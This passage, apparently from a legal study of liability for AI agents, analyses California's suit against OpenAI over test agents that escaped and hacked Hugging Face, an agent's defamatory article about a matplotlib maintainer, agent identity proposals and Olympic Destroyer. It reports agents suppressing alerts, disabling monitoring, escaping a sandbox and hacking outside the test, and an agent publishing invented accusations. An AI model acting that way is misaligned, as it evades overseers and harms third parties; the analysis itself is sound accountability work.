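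Some evidence supports this allegation. The August letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General and others quotes press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the amount of data. In October, OpenAI itself reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI can't answer this allegation by pointing to the agents' autonomy, because its staff made the promises.

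The testing is harder to fit into the statute. To prove an "unlawful" practice, the state must show that OpenAI broke another law. California's law on frontier AI models mainly requires companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Fortune (2026) describes deadlines of 15 days for harmful losses of control and 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent. But KQED found that the law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, because the duty to report loss of control applies to death and bodily injury. In August OpenAI argued that the law should also require companies to monitor models during training and testing. That suggests a defence, because it implies that no statute required such monitoring in July. Bonta can still argue that the testing was "unfair", which does not depend on a breach of another law, though judges have never agreed on one definition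 of the word.

### Public nuisance

Nuisance law originally dealt with blocked roads and foul smells, but Californian prosecutors have used it against manufacturers. In 2017 an appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing it was hazardous. The courts in that case looked at whether a company had helped to create the hazard, regardless of whether it still controlled the paint. That helps Bonta a good deal, because OpenAI's loss of control over its agents would be no defence if its testing created the danger.

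Bonta's difficulty is showing an injury to the public. The intruder opened five customer datasets at Hugging Face, and the attack ended in July. A judge could see that as a wrong only to one company and its customers. Bonta answers that the nuisance is the testing programme, which continues. He alleges that agents have also attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health records. He argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

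A judge might also think that legislators should deal with a risk this general. The Oklahoma Supreme Court took that view in 2021 when it overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. California courts do not have to follow that ruling, and the lead paint case suggests they are more willing to extend nuisance law.

### The 80 incidents

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI removes safeguards from its models during experiments, knew that the models behaved unpredictably, and tested them in an environment they could escape from. The agents' earlier escapes and OpenAI's decision to resume testing in July support his claim.

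OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, Xinhua reports. The higher number drew the most attention, but it does not show how serious the incidents were, how many happened before July, or when OpenAI learned of each one. The timing matters because only incidents OpenAI already knew about could have warned it. Bonta says the company refused to give him the details. His office served a subpoena on 30 September, and the lawsuit gives him a stronger way to get the records, because a judge can order OpenAI to produce them and penalise it if it does not.

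### OpenAI's reply

In OpenAI's first response, spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Smalley reports that Pusateri listed steps including publishing a technical report, notifying the organisations affected, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI did not have to set out a legal defence before mid-December.

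The steps it has taken since July may persuade a judge that an order is unnecessary, but they do not excuse earlier carelessness. (Nor could a claimant use them to prove it. California bars evidence of later repairs for that purpose, so that companies are not afraid to make them.)

Pusateri's point about other labs can also count against OpenAI. If every lab had found that its agents misbehave, OpenAI had more reason to expect it. Common practice also doesn't settle whether a company was careful. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the judges held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to take an obvious precaution.

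Four non-profits had already used the same point against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed on 12 November. Its examples include an Anthropic model that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

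Bonta argues in his suit that companies can develop these models safely and that OpenAI did not make the effort, while the non-profits argue in theirs that no reliable method of control exists. If the non-profits are right, better monitoring would not have been enough, and running the test at all was careless. They face an extra hurdle, because private parties can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have themselves lost money or property.

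### The defence that the AI acted alone

AB 316, a California statute in force since 1 January 2026, removes one argument that OpenAI might have made. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Hugging Face sued, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the agents had decided on the attack by themselves.

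Hugging Face would still need a cause of action, such as negligence, and would have to prove every part of it, because AB 316 does not create a claim. OpenAI could still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault, such as the cloud customer whose unprotected application the agents took over.

A defendant cannot avoid liability by arguing that the agents did it, but it can still argue that no careful developer would have expected them to. The two arguments are close, and a defendant's lawyer will try to turn the first into the second. The sensible reading is that autonomy is never a defense in itself, but a company can still show that it took reasonable care against the risks it ought to have known about. OpenAI would struggle to show that, given its record of escapes in May and June, but a small firm using a well-behaved commercial agent for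 the first time might succeed.

AB 316 is less certain to apply to Bonta's own case, because it refers to harm to the plaintiff, and the plaintiff here is the people of California as a whole. It probably covers the nuisance claim, but it does not affect the claim about misleading statements, which does not depend on what caused the break-in.

Regulators also have reasons to reject the defence. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. The Commission can act against a deceptive practice without proving that anyone intended to deceive, so on the chairman's view a company whose agent misleads customers would have few defences. In Britain, four regulators issued a *Joint statement on protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* on 30 October 2026. Courts do not have to follow regulators'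 statements, and consumer law would do little for Hugging Face because its grievance is not about anything OpenAI sold it.

### Vicarious liability and negligence

Vicarious liability is the obvious way to make a company pay for an act its managers did not order, but it covers the acts of employees and legal agents, and an AI agent is neither. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) compares an AI agent to an animal, which the law treats as property, so a person it injures sues its owner.

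If OpenAI had given the test to 700 human contractors on its staff, and they had broken into Hugging Face to improve their scores, it would probably have been liable for all of them, because they broke in while trying to do the job. A company that uses software instead does not face this form of liability.

OpenAI's employees also made decisions, so the gap in liability is smaller than it seems. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to a test run and let it continue. If that was careless, OpenAI is vicariously liable for it in the ordinary way. But the claimant then has to prove that a person made a careless decision, which is harder than proving the break-in.

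This amounts to a negligence claim, and Hugging Face would have a good case on the first three elements: duty, breach and causation. Californian law imposes a general duty of ordinary care, and the history of escapes is evidence that OpenAI breached it. The agents' own choices would break the chain of causation only if they were unforeseeable, which is hard to argue about hacking that occurred during a hacking test.

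The claim could fail on the fourth element, damage. In 2019 California's Supreme Court held that businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak could not recover lost income in negligence unless they had also suffered injury or property damage. Hugging Face spent money mainly on investigating, replacing credentials and repairing its systems, so it would have to persuade a judge that the intrusion had damaged its property. Under the same rule, a power company whose equipment burnt out in an attack on a substation could sue, but a factory that only lost a day's production probably could not.

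Mukherjee and Chang think autonomy does more to protect the humans involved. In their example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches others that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful, general instruction and didn't know about the copying, and the agents can't be sued. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat an agent's behavior as evidence about the people behind it. The agent's pursuit of a goal would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design for the care its makers took.

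The last of these is sensible, and any judge in a negligence case would already look at safety design. Using the agent's goals as a proxy for human intent is riskier. OpenAI's agents plainly aimed to get into Hugging Face, but that isn't evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to. The paper's example is also harder than the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user.

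### Computer crime

The agents used credentials that were not theirs and entered systems without permission, which hackers go to prison for. But the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Even the offence of recklessly causing damage requires intentional access. As Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in, and Congress may need to act.

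OpenAI's staff intended the agents to hack the targets in the test. Resuming the test in July may have been reckless, but that does not mean they intended to break into Hugging Face. Prosecutors could argue that someone at OpenAI suspected the agents were acting outside the test and deliberately avoided finding out, which American courts treat as knowledge. Nothing published so far shows that anyone did. The operators whom Anthropic caught in 2025, by contrast, chose their targets and approved the intrusions. A person who commits a crime through a child or a trained animal is as guilty as if acting alone, and the same reasoning covers people who use an AI agent to commit one.

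The Act also allows victims to sue for their losses, but it excludes claims for the negligent design of software, so Hugging Face could not use it to claim that careless testing was hacking.

Companies can also commit crimes, and the American rule is one of the broadest in the world. Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision about a railway's secret rebates, a company has been guilty of a crime if any employee, however junior, commits it in the course of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. But there must be a guilty employee. Some courts will combine what several employees knew, which might apply to OpenAI, where nobody had put the early warning signs together. Judges have been much more reluctant to combine employees' knowledge into an intention that no single person had.

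To convict a company, English law used to require a guilty "directing mind", usually a director. Since 2023 a company can also be guilty if a senior manager commits the offence while acting within actual or apparent authority. Parliament first applied this to economic crimes such as fraud, and the government's Crime and Policing Bill set out to extend it to every offence, including hacking. The reform widens the group of people whose guilt counts against the company, but if nobody ordered the agent's actions, nobody in the wider group is guilty either.

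### Strict liability for products

A claimant who cannot prove fault may prefer a rule that does not require it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. The maker of a defective product must compensate people the product injures, even if the maker was careful. If a case is too technical for the claimant to prove the defect, the court can presume it. A maker that withholds evidence a judge ordered it to disclose faces the same presumption.

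Hugging Face could not use these rules even if the attack had happened in Europe in 2027. Only human beings can claim, and only for injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, or loss of data they do not use for work. A maker is also not liable for a product it never put on the market, and nearly all the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased model.

The directive would be more useful to someone who bought an AI agent that deleted their family photographs. It could also help a patient who was injured when an agent shut down a hospital and who could show that the agent was defective. An agent that follows instructions to break into hospitals might count as defective, but a court would have to decide how much safety the public is entitled to expect from a general-purpose tool that a criminal has deliberately misused.

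### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes the "canine agentic framework" of Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard, which is modeled on medieval English law. That law distinguished ordinary dogs, dangerous dogs with owners, wild foxes (which people tolerated) and wolves (which they killed). The framework would classify AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether anyone can be held accountable for them.

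A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, because it poses little risk and has a clear owner who must put its mistakes right. Software that decides which emergency patients to treat first is like a pit bull, which also has an owner but needs closer regulation. A freely downloadable model that thousands of people have copied and modified is like a fox, because it poses little risk but nobody is responsible for every copy. A dangerous system with no meaningful human oversight and nobody identifiable to blame is like a wolf.

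The Hugging Face attack doesn't seem to fit the wolf scenario by the framework's own two criteria, though Farrar gives it as one version. The agents were dangerous, but OpenAI had built them, was running them on its own computers and eventually stopped them, so they were escaped pit bulls. Calling them wolves suggests that nobody is accountable, which would suit OpenAI.

The classification is more useful for deciding how to regulate a system than for deciding who should pay after an accident. Modern animal law has a more precise rule for the second question. In many American states, the owner of a dog that has shown unusually dangerous tendencies is strictly liable if the owner knew or had reason to know about them, meaning the claimant does not have to prove fault. Applied to AI, this rule would have made OpenAI strictly liable once it had seen its agents escape in May or June, while a company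 with no such warning would still be judged under the ordinary law of negligence.

The law has a similar rule for dangerous things that escape. In Rylands v Fletcher, decided in England in 1868, a mill owner had to pay when water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless. American courts apply a related rule to activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous however carefully people do them. Running hundreds of hacking agents with reduced safeguards seems like a fair candidate for this rule. But the animal rule and the blasting rule both deal with physical harm, so a judge would have to extend them to cover stolen data.

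### Developer, deployer or both?

Strict attribution would go further than any of these rules by treating whatever an AI agent does as the act of the company behind it, with no need to prove fault, a defect or earlier warnings. The best argument for it is the comparison with employees. A company that gains from having agents do its work would bear the risks of that work, and could not reduce its liability by replacing staff with software. Victims would also not need to prove carelessness using logs that the defendant controls. The economist Steven Shavell argued for strict liability more generally because courts judging negligence consider how carefully people do something but not how often. Under negligence law, a lab could take every reasonable precaution, run ten times as many tests and cause ten times as many accidents without owing anything.

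The case against strict liability is that a careful company would pay as much per accident as a careless one, though it should have fewer accidents. The cost may also keep useful agents off the market, and a company cannot pay more than it owns or has insured. The non-profits' complaint quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. A company would be unlikely to fully compensate the victims of a disaster on that scale, so liability cannot replace rules to prevent one.

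Even if strict attribution is a good idea, the law still has to specify which company is liable. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees the main gaps in liability around model developers. Developers know most about how a model behaves, can correct a fault for every user at once and usually have more money than their customers. But a developer does not choose the agent's task or the passwords it gets, and a developer of downloadable models cannot switch off downloaded copies. If developers were strictly liable for everything their models did, Anthropic would have had to pay for intrusions by hackers who lied to get its model to work for them.

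A deployer chooses the goal, sets the limits and takes the profit, much as an employer does. The main objection to holding it liable is that a small firm cannot inspect the model it rents and may have no money when something goes wrong. Roman law faced a comparable problem because slaves traded for their masters but had no legal personality. As Mukherjee and Chang explain, a master who had ordered a transaction owed the full amount, while one who had only given the slave a fund to manage owed at most the fund's value. A cap like that is tolerable for a trading partner, who can ask about the fund beforehand, but it would be unfair to a hospital that never chose to deal with the agent.

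Making both companies liable would be best for the victim, who could collect everything from either one and leave the two to divide the cost. But large developers write the contracts and would probably require deployers to repay them, so the small firms would end up paying.

The most convincing version makes the deployer strictly liable and the developer liable for defects, and counts the developer as a deployer when it runs its own agents. Under that rule, OpenAI would be liable for Hugging Face's losses regardless of who should have noticed what in June. In the substation case, the power company could recover from the security firm without proving what the firm's staff had typed, and the firm could claim against the developer if the agent had ignored a clear instruction to carry out only a survey. The firm might well go bankrupt before paying, which is a reason to require insurance. The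 rule would not affect the neighbouring government, because a national rule about companies does not change what a claimant must prove under Article 8.

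## An agent nobody could trace: identity and delegation systems

Making the deployer liable for what its AI agent does helps a victim only if somebody can find the deployer. In February 2026, an AI agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh by name. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, could not find out who had deployed it.

### The article about Scott Shambaugh

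The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had proposed a change to matplotlib's code on the code-sharing site GitHub. Matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand any new code, so Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent then searched his past work and posted an article of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included invented details. Shambaugh described this in four blog posts, beginning on 12 February with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, and he warned that no central company could shut such agents down.

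Nobody claimed the agent at first. Using public GitHub data, Shambaugh worked out that it had been active day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the article about eight hours in. No human works like that, but the pattern does not show whether a human sent an instruction during that time. He asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if they wished, and to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

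The operator wrote to Shambaugh anonymously about six days after the article appeared. In his fourth post, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reprints, Shambaugh quotes the operator's account of a "social experiment" in which the agent was supposed to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about it. The operator kept the agent on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything it did. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before publication, and left the agent running afterwards.

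The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be "an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared.

The operator's name never became public. Neither did any log of the agent's activity beyond GitHub, so outsiders cannot check whether the operator ordered the attack. Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the article without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are well-informed guesses, based on details such as the speed of the research and the apostrophes, which were curly in the operator's message and straight in the agent's posts.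 According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026), the operator then deleted the virtual machine and its server, which were probably the best remaining evidence.

Shambaugh called the agent "untraceable", which is a little too strong. GitHub presumably had the account's registration details, and the model companies had a paying customer. A judge could have ordered them to hand over what they held. But getting such an order is slow and expensive for a volunteer, and American judges usually want to see a plausible claim before they unmask an anonymous speaker. Knowing the operator's name also would not have shown what the operator had told the agent to do.

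### Identifiers and signed delegation

Researchers had proposed remedies before the article appeared. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests attaching an identifier to some of an agent's outputs, so that others can link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an identifier refer to an instance, meaning one running copy of a system, such as a single chat session. It compares this to aircraft IDs, which identify one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about others of its type. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most justified where an AI system could have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting real people.

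*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats incident response as the main use of agent IDs. A computer's operating system numbers every running program, so the user can stop one that misbehaves without switching off the machine. An agent's ID could work the same way. With one, GitHub could have asked whoever hosted MJ Rathbun to stop that one agent.

Anyone can copy a plain identifier. Digital signatures solve that problem. The signer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. Software uses the private key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that this private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the message since.

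*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to link an agent to its user through three signed records. One confirms who the user is, another identifies the agent, and the third, a delegation credential, connects the two and sets out what the agent may do for the user and for how long. The design extends the systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another.

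Outsiders also need a way to look the agent up. South and colleagues distinguish a local identifier, which like a staff number has meaning only within one organisation's systems, from a global identifier that works anywhere on the internet. If the organisation can match the two, an outsider who sees the global identifier can ask the organisation to confirm that the agent exists.

### One order through the chain

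Suppose the office manager of a charity wants forty stacking chairs by Friday and lets an AI agent spend up to €2,000 on them. With all the proposed systems in place, the order would leave this trail:

1. The charity's login service signs a statement that the manager has logged in.
2. The company that hosts the agent signs a statement identifying the instance she is using.
3. The manager signs a delegation credential that allows this instance to search for and order furniture on the charity's account until Friday.
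4. She signs a purchase mandate for forty stacking chairs at no more than €2,000. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, calls this kind of advance approval an "intent mandate".
5. The agent starts a copy of itself to compare prices and signs a narrower credential for it, which covers reading shops' pages but not ordering.
6. The copy visits a shop's website. Its requests carry signatures in the format of Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for automated visitors to websites. The shop fetches the host's public key from a published address and checks them.
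7. The shop signs an offer of forty chairs at €46 each, or €1,840. The original agent accepts, since this is within the limit. Through a separate payment mandate, the charity's bank learns that an AI agent placed the order and that the manager was not present to confirm it.

If the charity later denies ordering the chairs, the bank can trace the payment back to the offer, the agent and the manager's signature. Each record has to refer to the one before it, or the bank will have genuine signatures but no proof that they belong to the same order.

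The chain has gaps even when every signature is genuine. In the early drafts of Web Bot Auth, the signature must cover the website's address and a period of validity, but not the content of the request. The shop could therefore prove that the host's software visited, but would need other records to prove what it asked for. The key belongs to the service that runs the agent, so the shop learns nothing about the manager from this signature alone.

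A signature shows only that somebody used a key, and a thief who has the key can sign as well as its owner. A shop could also hide text on its page that tricks the agent into picking worse chairs, and every check would still succeed. The mandate would at least cap the loss at €2,000, but its value depends on how specific it is. If the manager had authorised "whatever the office needs", her signature would be weak evidence that she had approved the chairs.

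### Adoption by late 2026

The parts of this chain are at different stages of development. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on Web Bot Auth in 2025. By then OpenAI was already signing its ChatGPT agent's web requests, and Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, was checking such signatures. Signed mandates are one of several competing approaches to agent payments.

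The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, five days after Shambaugh's first post. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that it came with a request for information on agent security and a concept paper on identity and authorisation, with comments on the paper due by 2 April. According to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards*, NIST's cybersecurity centre is interested in a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to software agents. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence what regulators and government buyers expect. The concept paper is mainly about agents inside businesses, not those that hobbyists run on home computers.

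By November 2026, Blycha and colleagues could list many working protocols and products. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, had reached a new version in July, and Microsoft was selling a system for managing agents' identities within a company. They found that these protocols were "maturing quickly" but that none closed the legal attribution gap. To close it, they propose an independent register that would tie every agent to a legal person and allow the agent's authority to be revoked.

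*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agent products, found that most of them had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. These are established products with companies behind them. An operator who assembles an agent from free software, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, has even less reason to label it, and no law or standard required this operator to do so.

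### Forty copies and one owner

In the charity's order, the agent made one copy of itself. If it had made forty, and some of those had made more, it would be unclear how many agents there were and which of them a credential covered. *How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, separates two versions of the problem. "Thin" identity links an AI system's action to a responsible human, while "thick" identity divides AI systems into distinct agents with stable goals, so that the law could penalise the right one.

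Thick identity is much harder. In their example, a user asks an AI agent to improve a home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and launches small, cheap models that disappear when the job is done. Months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The copies might share one goal or have different ones. Developers can also replace an agent's model, instructions and memory piece by piece, with no obvious point at which it becomes a different agent.

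One proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity owned by identifiable humans and run by AI systems. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. Whoever holds its master key could act for it and issue limited tokens to other AI systems, for example allowing one to inspect settings and another to spend up to $100. A public register would list the owners and the public keys, so that a bank could check a token in a fraction of a second.

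Any act carrying a valid A-corp credential would be the A-corp's act. The company could not argue that one copy had exceeded its role, as an employer sometimes can with an employee, because the law would not treat the copies as separate actors. In the substation case, investigators could trace the intruding copy's token back to the security firm, however many copies were running.

This is a good answer to the thin problem, although that problem needs only the register and the tokens. A deployer could sign for its agents' acts under its own name without creating a new kind of company. In the Hugging Face attack, it made no difference to OpenAI's position whether 700 agents or one had broken in, because all of them were OpenAI's.

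The new legal entity is meant to solve the thick problem. The argument is that every goal requires resources, especially computing power, so an AI system in charge of an A-corp would protect the company's assets, share its key only with systems that had compatible goals, and avoid wrongs that led to damages. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt, and the survivors would behave like single agents with consistent goals, without anyone having to look inside the models.

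One objection to this is that AI systems do not want anything or fear punishment. The authors reply that their proposal only requires the systems to adjust their behaviour when the costs change. Some safety researchers worry that an AI system might behave well until it had enough resources to turn on people, and that A-corps would supply those resources. The authors respond that courts could see and seize assets held in an A-corp, whereas a hostile system without one would gather them in secret. Another fear is that A-corps would come to own much of the economy, and here the authors point to taxes and to voters' power to restrict A-corps.

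Legal scholar Lynn LoPucki would ban algorithms from running businesses, because he expects businesses run this way to be useful mainly for crime and to move to whichever country regulates them least. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think governments could counter this by controlling access to large markets and computing power.

The case for A-corps is weakest in its claim that an agent needs lawful assets to function. OpenAI's agents took over a stranger's machine and ran their campaign from it without paying for anything. An agent that can steal computing power has less to lose when a court empties its A-corp's account. Blycha and colleagues also cite Anthropic research from October 2026 suggesting that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

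Victims might also do badly. Under the proposal's preferred rule of limited liability, an owner would normally lose only what they had put into the A-corp, unless a court set aside the company's separate status, for example because it had too little capital. That cap has the same drawback as the Roman master's fund when the victim is a stranger. The proposal leaves open a move to unlimited liability if experience favours it, and that seems the better starting point for accidents involving strangers.

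An A-corp would do little to help a victim bring a claim against a state. The victim would learn who owned the A-corp but would still have to connect that owner to a government.

### Matching records to legal tests

The records described so far differ in which legal test they help to prove, and none of them proves state responsibility on its own.

| Record | What it can prove | Where it helps | What it leaves open |
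|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which running copy acted, and who hosted it | Technical attribution | Who gave the copy its task |
| Signed web request | That software using a certain key contacted a certain site at a certain time | Technical attribution | The user, and often the content of the request |
| Delegation credential | Who authorised the agent, for what and until when | Instruction, if an official signed it or ordered the signer to act; a company's authorisation | Orders sent by other means |
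| Purchase or task mandate | That the signer approved a specific act | Instruction; whether a company is bound by a contract | Acts beyond the mandate |
| Intervention log | Who started, approved, paused, redirected or stopped the agent | Effective control | Whether someone who did nothing was watching |
| Register of owners | The human or company behind the agent | Suing the company; finding witnesses | Any link between the owner and a state |
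| Bank records, contracts and minutes, kept apart from the agent | Who paid for an operation and helped plan it | Overall control | Who ordered the particular act |

A mandate most closely matches the instruction test because it records somebody approving something specific. But a mandate signed by the security firm's director would prove only that the firm told its software to shut down the substation. To attribute the shutdown to the neighbouring government, the claimant would need an official's signature on the order to the firm, or some other proof that the firm was following an official's order. A signed credential can also help the defence. If the firm produced one that allowed only a survey of public systems, it would support the director's story.

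The most useful record for assessing effective control is a log of human intervention that shows who could start the agent, who approved its main steps and who could stop it. In the earlier version of the substation case, such a log would include the ministry officer's approvals.

An empty log of interventions is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that a supervisor was satisfied with every step or that there was no supervisor. An unused power to stop the agent is not enough to establish control, as the contras' case showed. Blycha and colleagues mention a platform, launched by the chipmaker NVIDIA in September 2026, that confines each agent and can use separate hardware to quarantine it. That would be a better place to record interventions than the agent's own memory.

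Identity systems would help least in proving overall control, because the evidence for it lies in budgets, meetings and arms deliveries. An agent might pick up a fragment of that evidence by processing an invoice or reading a planning document. The account that paid for the agent's computing power is a better lead, but the provider holds that record. Even a complete chain of signatures from operator to agent would not show the operator's relationship with the government, which would still have to be proved, as in 1986, through witnesses, leaks and accountants.

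### Agents that would never enrol

A government that wants to deny an operation has no reason to give its AI agents credentials that identify it. Its hackers can download a model and run it without credentials on rented or stolen machines. They can also use a front company or stolen keys. *How to Count AIs* predicts that wrongdoers will hide behind many entities and false identities, and notes that starting another AI instance is far easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a company. The paper also argues that the market probably would not make registration universal. Some buyers and sellers prefer secrecy, and accident victims have no chance to ask for credentials beforehand.

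Registration could still help by excluding those who refuse it. Under the proposal, agents that take significant actions would have to present credentials, and businesses would have to check them. Unregistered agents would lose access to ordinary financial services, and a business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. A covert operation would then have to do without legitimate banks and cloud providers or obtain a credential, perhaps through a front company. Setting up such a company leaves incorporation papers and payment records that can link the operation to its sponsor.

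How well a service can exclude unidentified agents depends on who else uses it. A power company's control network expects very few visitors and could refuse every request without a recognised credential. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that credentials are harder to require where a service also deals with other kinds of software or with people. A newspaper's website, for example, has to admit millions of unidentified readers, and an agent can imitate a reader's browser.

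Investigators can also conclude little from a missing credential. If the agent at the substation carried none, that would not clear the security firm, because the firm could have run an unregistered agent alongside its registered ones. It would not implicate a government either, because criminals, students and careless laboratories also run agents without credentials. Investigators could say at most that whoever ran the agent was not acting openly.

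A register might have more effect on due diligence. After Corfu Channel, whether a state met that duty depends largely on what it knew. A government that kept a register of agents and their owners could identify the owner of an enrolled agent within minutes of a complaint, and would find it hard to plead ignorance if it then did nothing. The register would matter if a registered agent strayed into a foreign hospital's systems, but not if the agent were covert. Some governments may prefer not to keep a register because it would make ignorance harder to claim.

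### The cost to privacy

Shambaugh called for rules on identifying AI agents and tracing their owners, and for platforms to enforce them. Yet when he found clues to the location and background of MJ Rathbun's operator, he did not publish them, because he did not think a witch hunt would be productive. A public register of owners would have removed that choice and exposed the operator to the anger of strangers within hours, over an article the operator may not have ordered.

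Agent IDs can also endanger people who have done nothing wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that IDs could help attackers target particular agents and their users. If an agent used one identifier everywhere, websites could also combine their records and learn that the same person had asked about a debt, an illness and a divorce lawyer. Giving the agent a different identifier for each site would prevent much of this, but the issuer would still need to be able to match the identifiers after a serious incident.

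*How to Count AIs* takes credit cards as its model. A shop checks that a card is valid, while the bank knows who holds it and reveals the name only through legal process. An agent's credential could work the same way. This would protect users from shops and strangers, but much less from the state. A dissident whose government keeps the register, or can order the issuer to open it, would be unwise to publish anything through a registered agent.

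The proposed rules would not apply to people acting for themselves, but a website often cannot tell a person from an agent imitating one. To keep out unregistered agents, it may have to ask every visitor to prove they are human, which would put the burden of identifying agents on people who have never used one.

The limited scope that Chan and colleagues suggest is therefore more attractive than universal registration. Credentials seem justified for agents that move money, sign contracts or enter critical systems, where people already expect to identify themselves. They are harder to justify for an agent that only reads public pages. Publishing falls between the two, because a rule strict enough to cover MJ Rathbun would also cover anonymous critics who post their work through an agent.

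Shambaugh could have gotten much of what he needed without learning the operator's name. With a sealed credential, GitHub could have reached the operator and stopped the agent on the first day, and a judge could have released the name if Shambaugh had sued. But the credential would not have preserved the operator's messages to the agent, which would show whether anyone ordered the article, because they were on the server that the operator deleted.

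## Olympic Destroyer: what forged evidence does to attribution

MJ Rathbun's operator deleted a server, which left outsiders unable to say who had ordered the article about Scott Shambaugh. Forging evidence can do more harm than deleting it, because investigators may confidently accuse the wrong person. The best-known attempt at forgery did not involve AI. In February 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, using malicious software with planted clues pointing to North Korea.

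### The attack and the first suspects

The software, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, deleted files and shut down computers during the opening ceremony on 9 February. The Games' website went offline, spectators could not print their tickets, and reporters at the ceremony lost wireless internet.

Security companies soon found similarities with the tools of several hacking groups. Talos, Cisco's security research arm, reviewed them later that month. Some pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Olympic Destroyer looked for a file whose name resembled one from a theft at a bank in Bangladesh, and it erased large files in the same unusual way as a Lazarus program, by overwriting only the first 4,096 bytes. SecurityWeek reported that Intezer, a company that specialises in recognising reused code, had found others that pointed to China. Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5 per cent of its code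 with a tool of one Chinese group, and a function for making encryption keys with another group. It also spread through networks much like NotPetya, a destructive program that the American and British governments blamed on Russia the same month.

Talos found an innocent explanation for most of this. Researchers had already published the Lazarus file names and erasing method, so anyone could copy them. The code shared with the first Chinese group came from Mimikatz, a free password-stealing tool. Talos called the evidence contradictory and named no culprit. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* also named no culprit, after finding small overlaps with many unrelated groups.

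American intelligence officials were more certain. According to the South China Morning Post's *Russia 'hacked the Olympics'*, they said Russian military spies had carried out the attack and tried to make it look North Korean. But they spoke anonymously, so outsiders could not weigh their evidence.

### The copied build record

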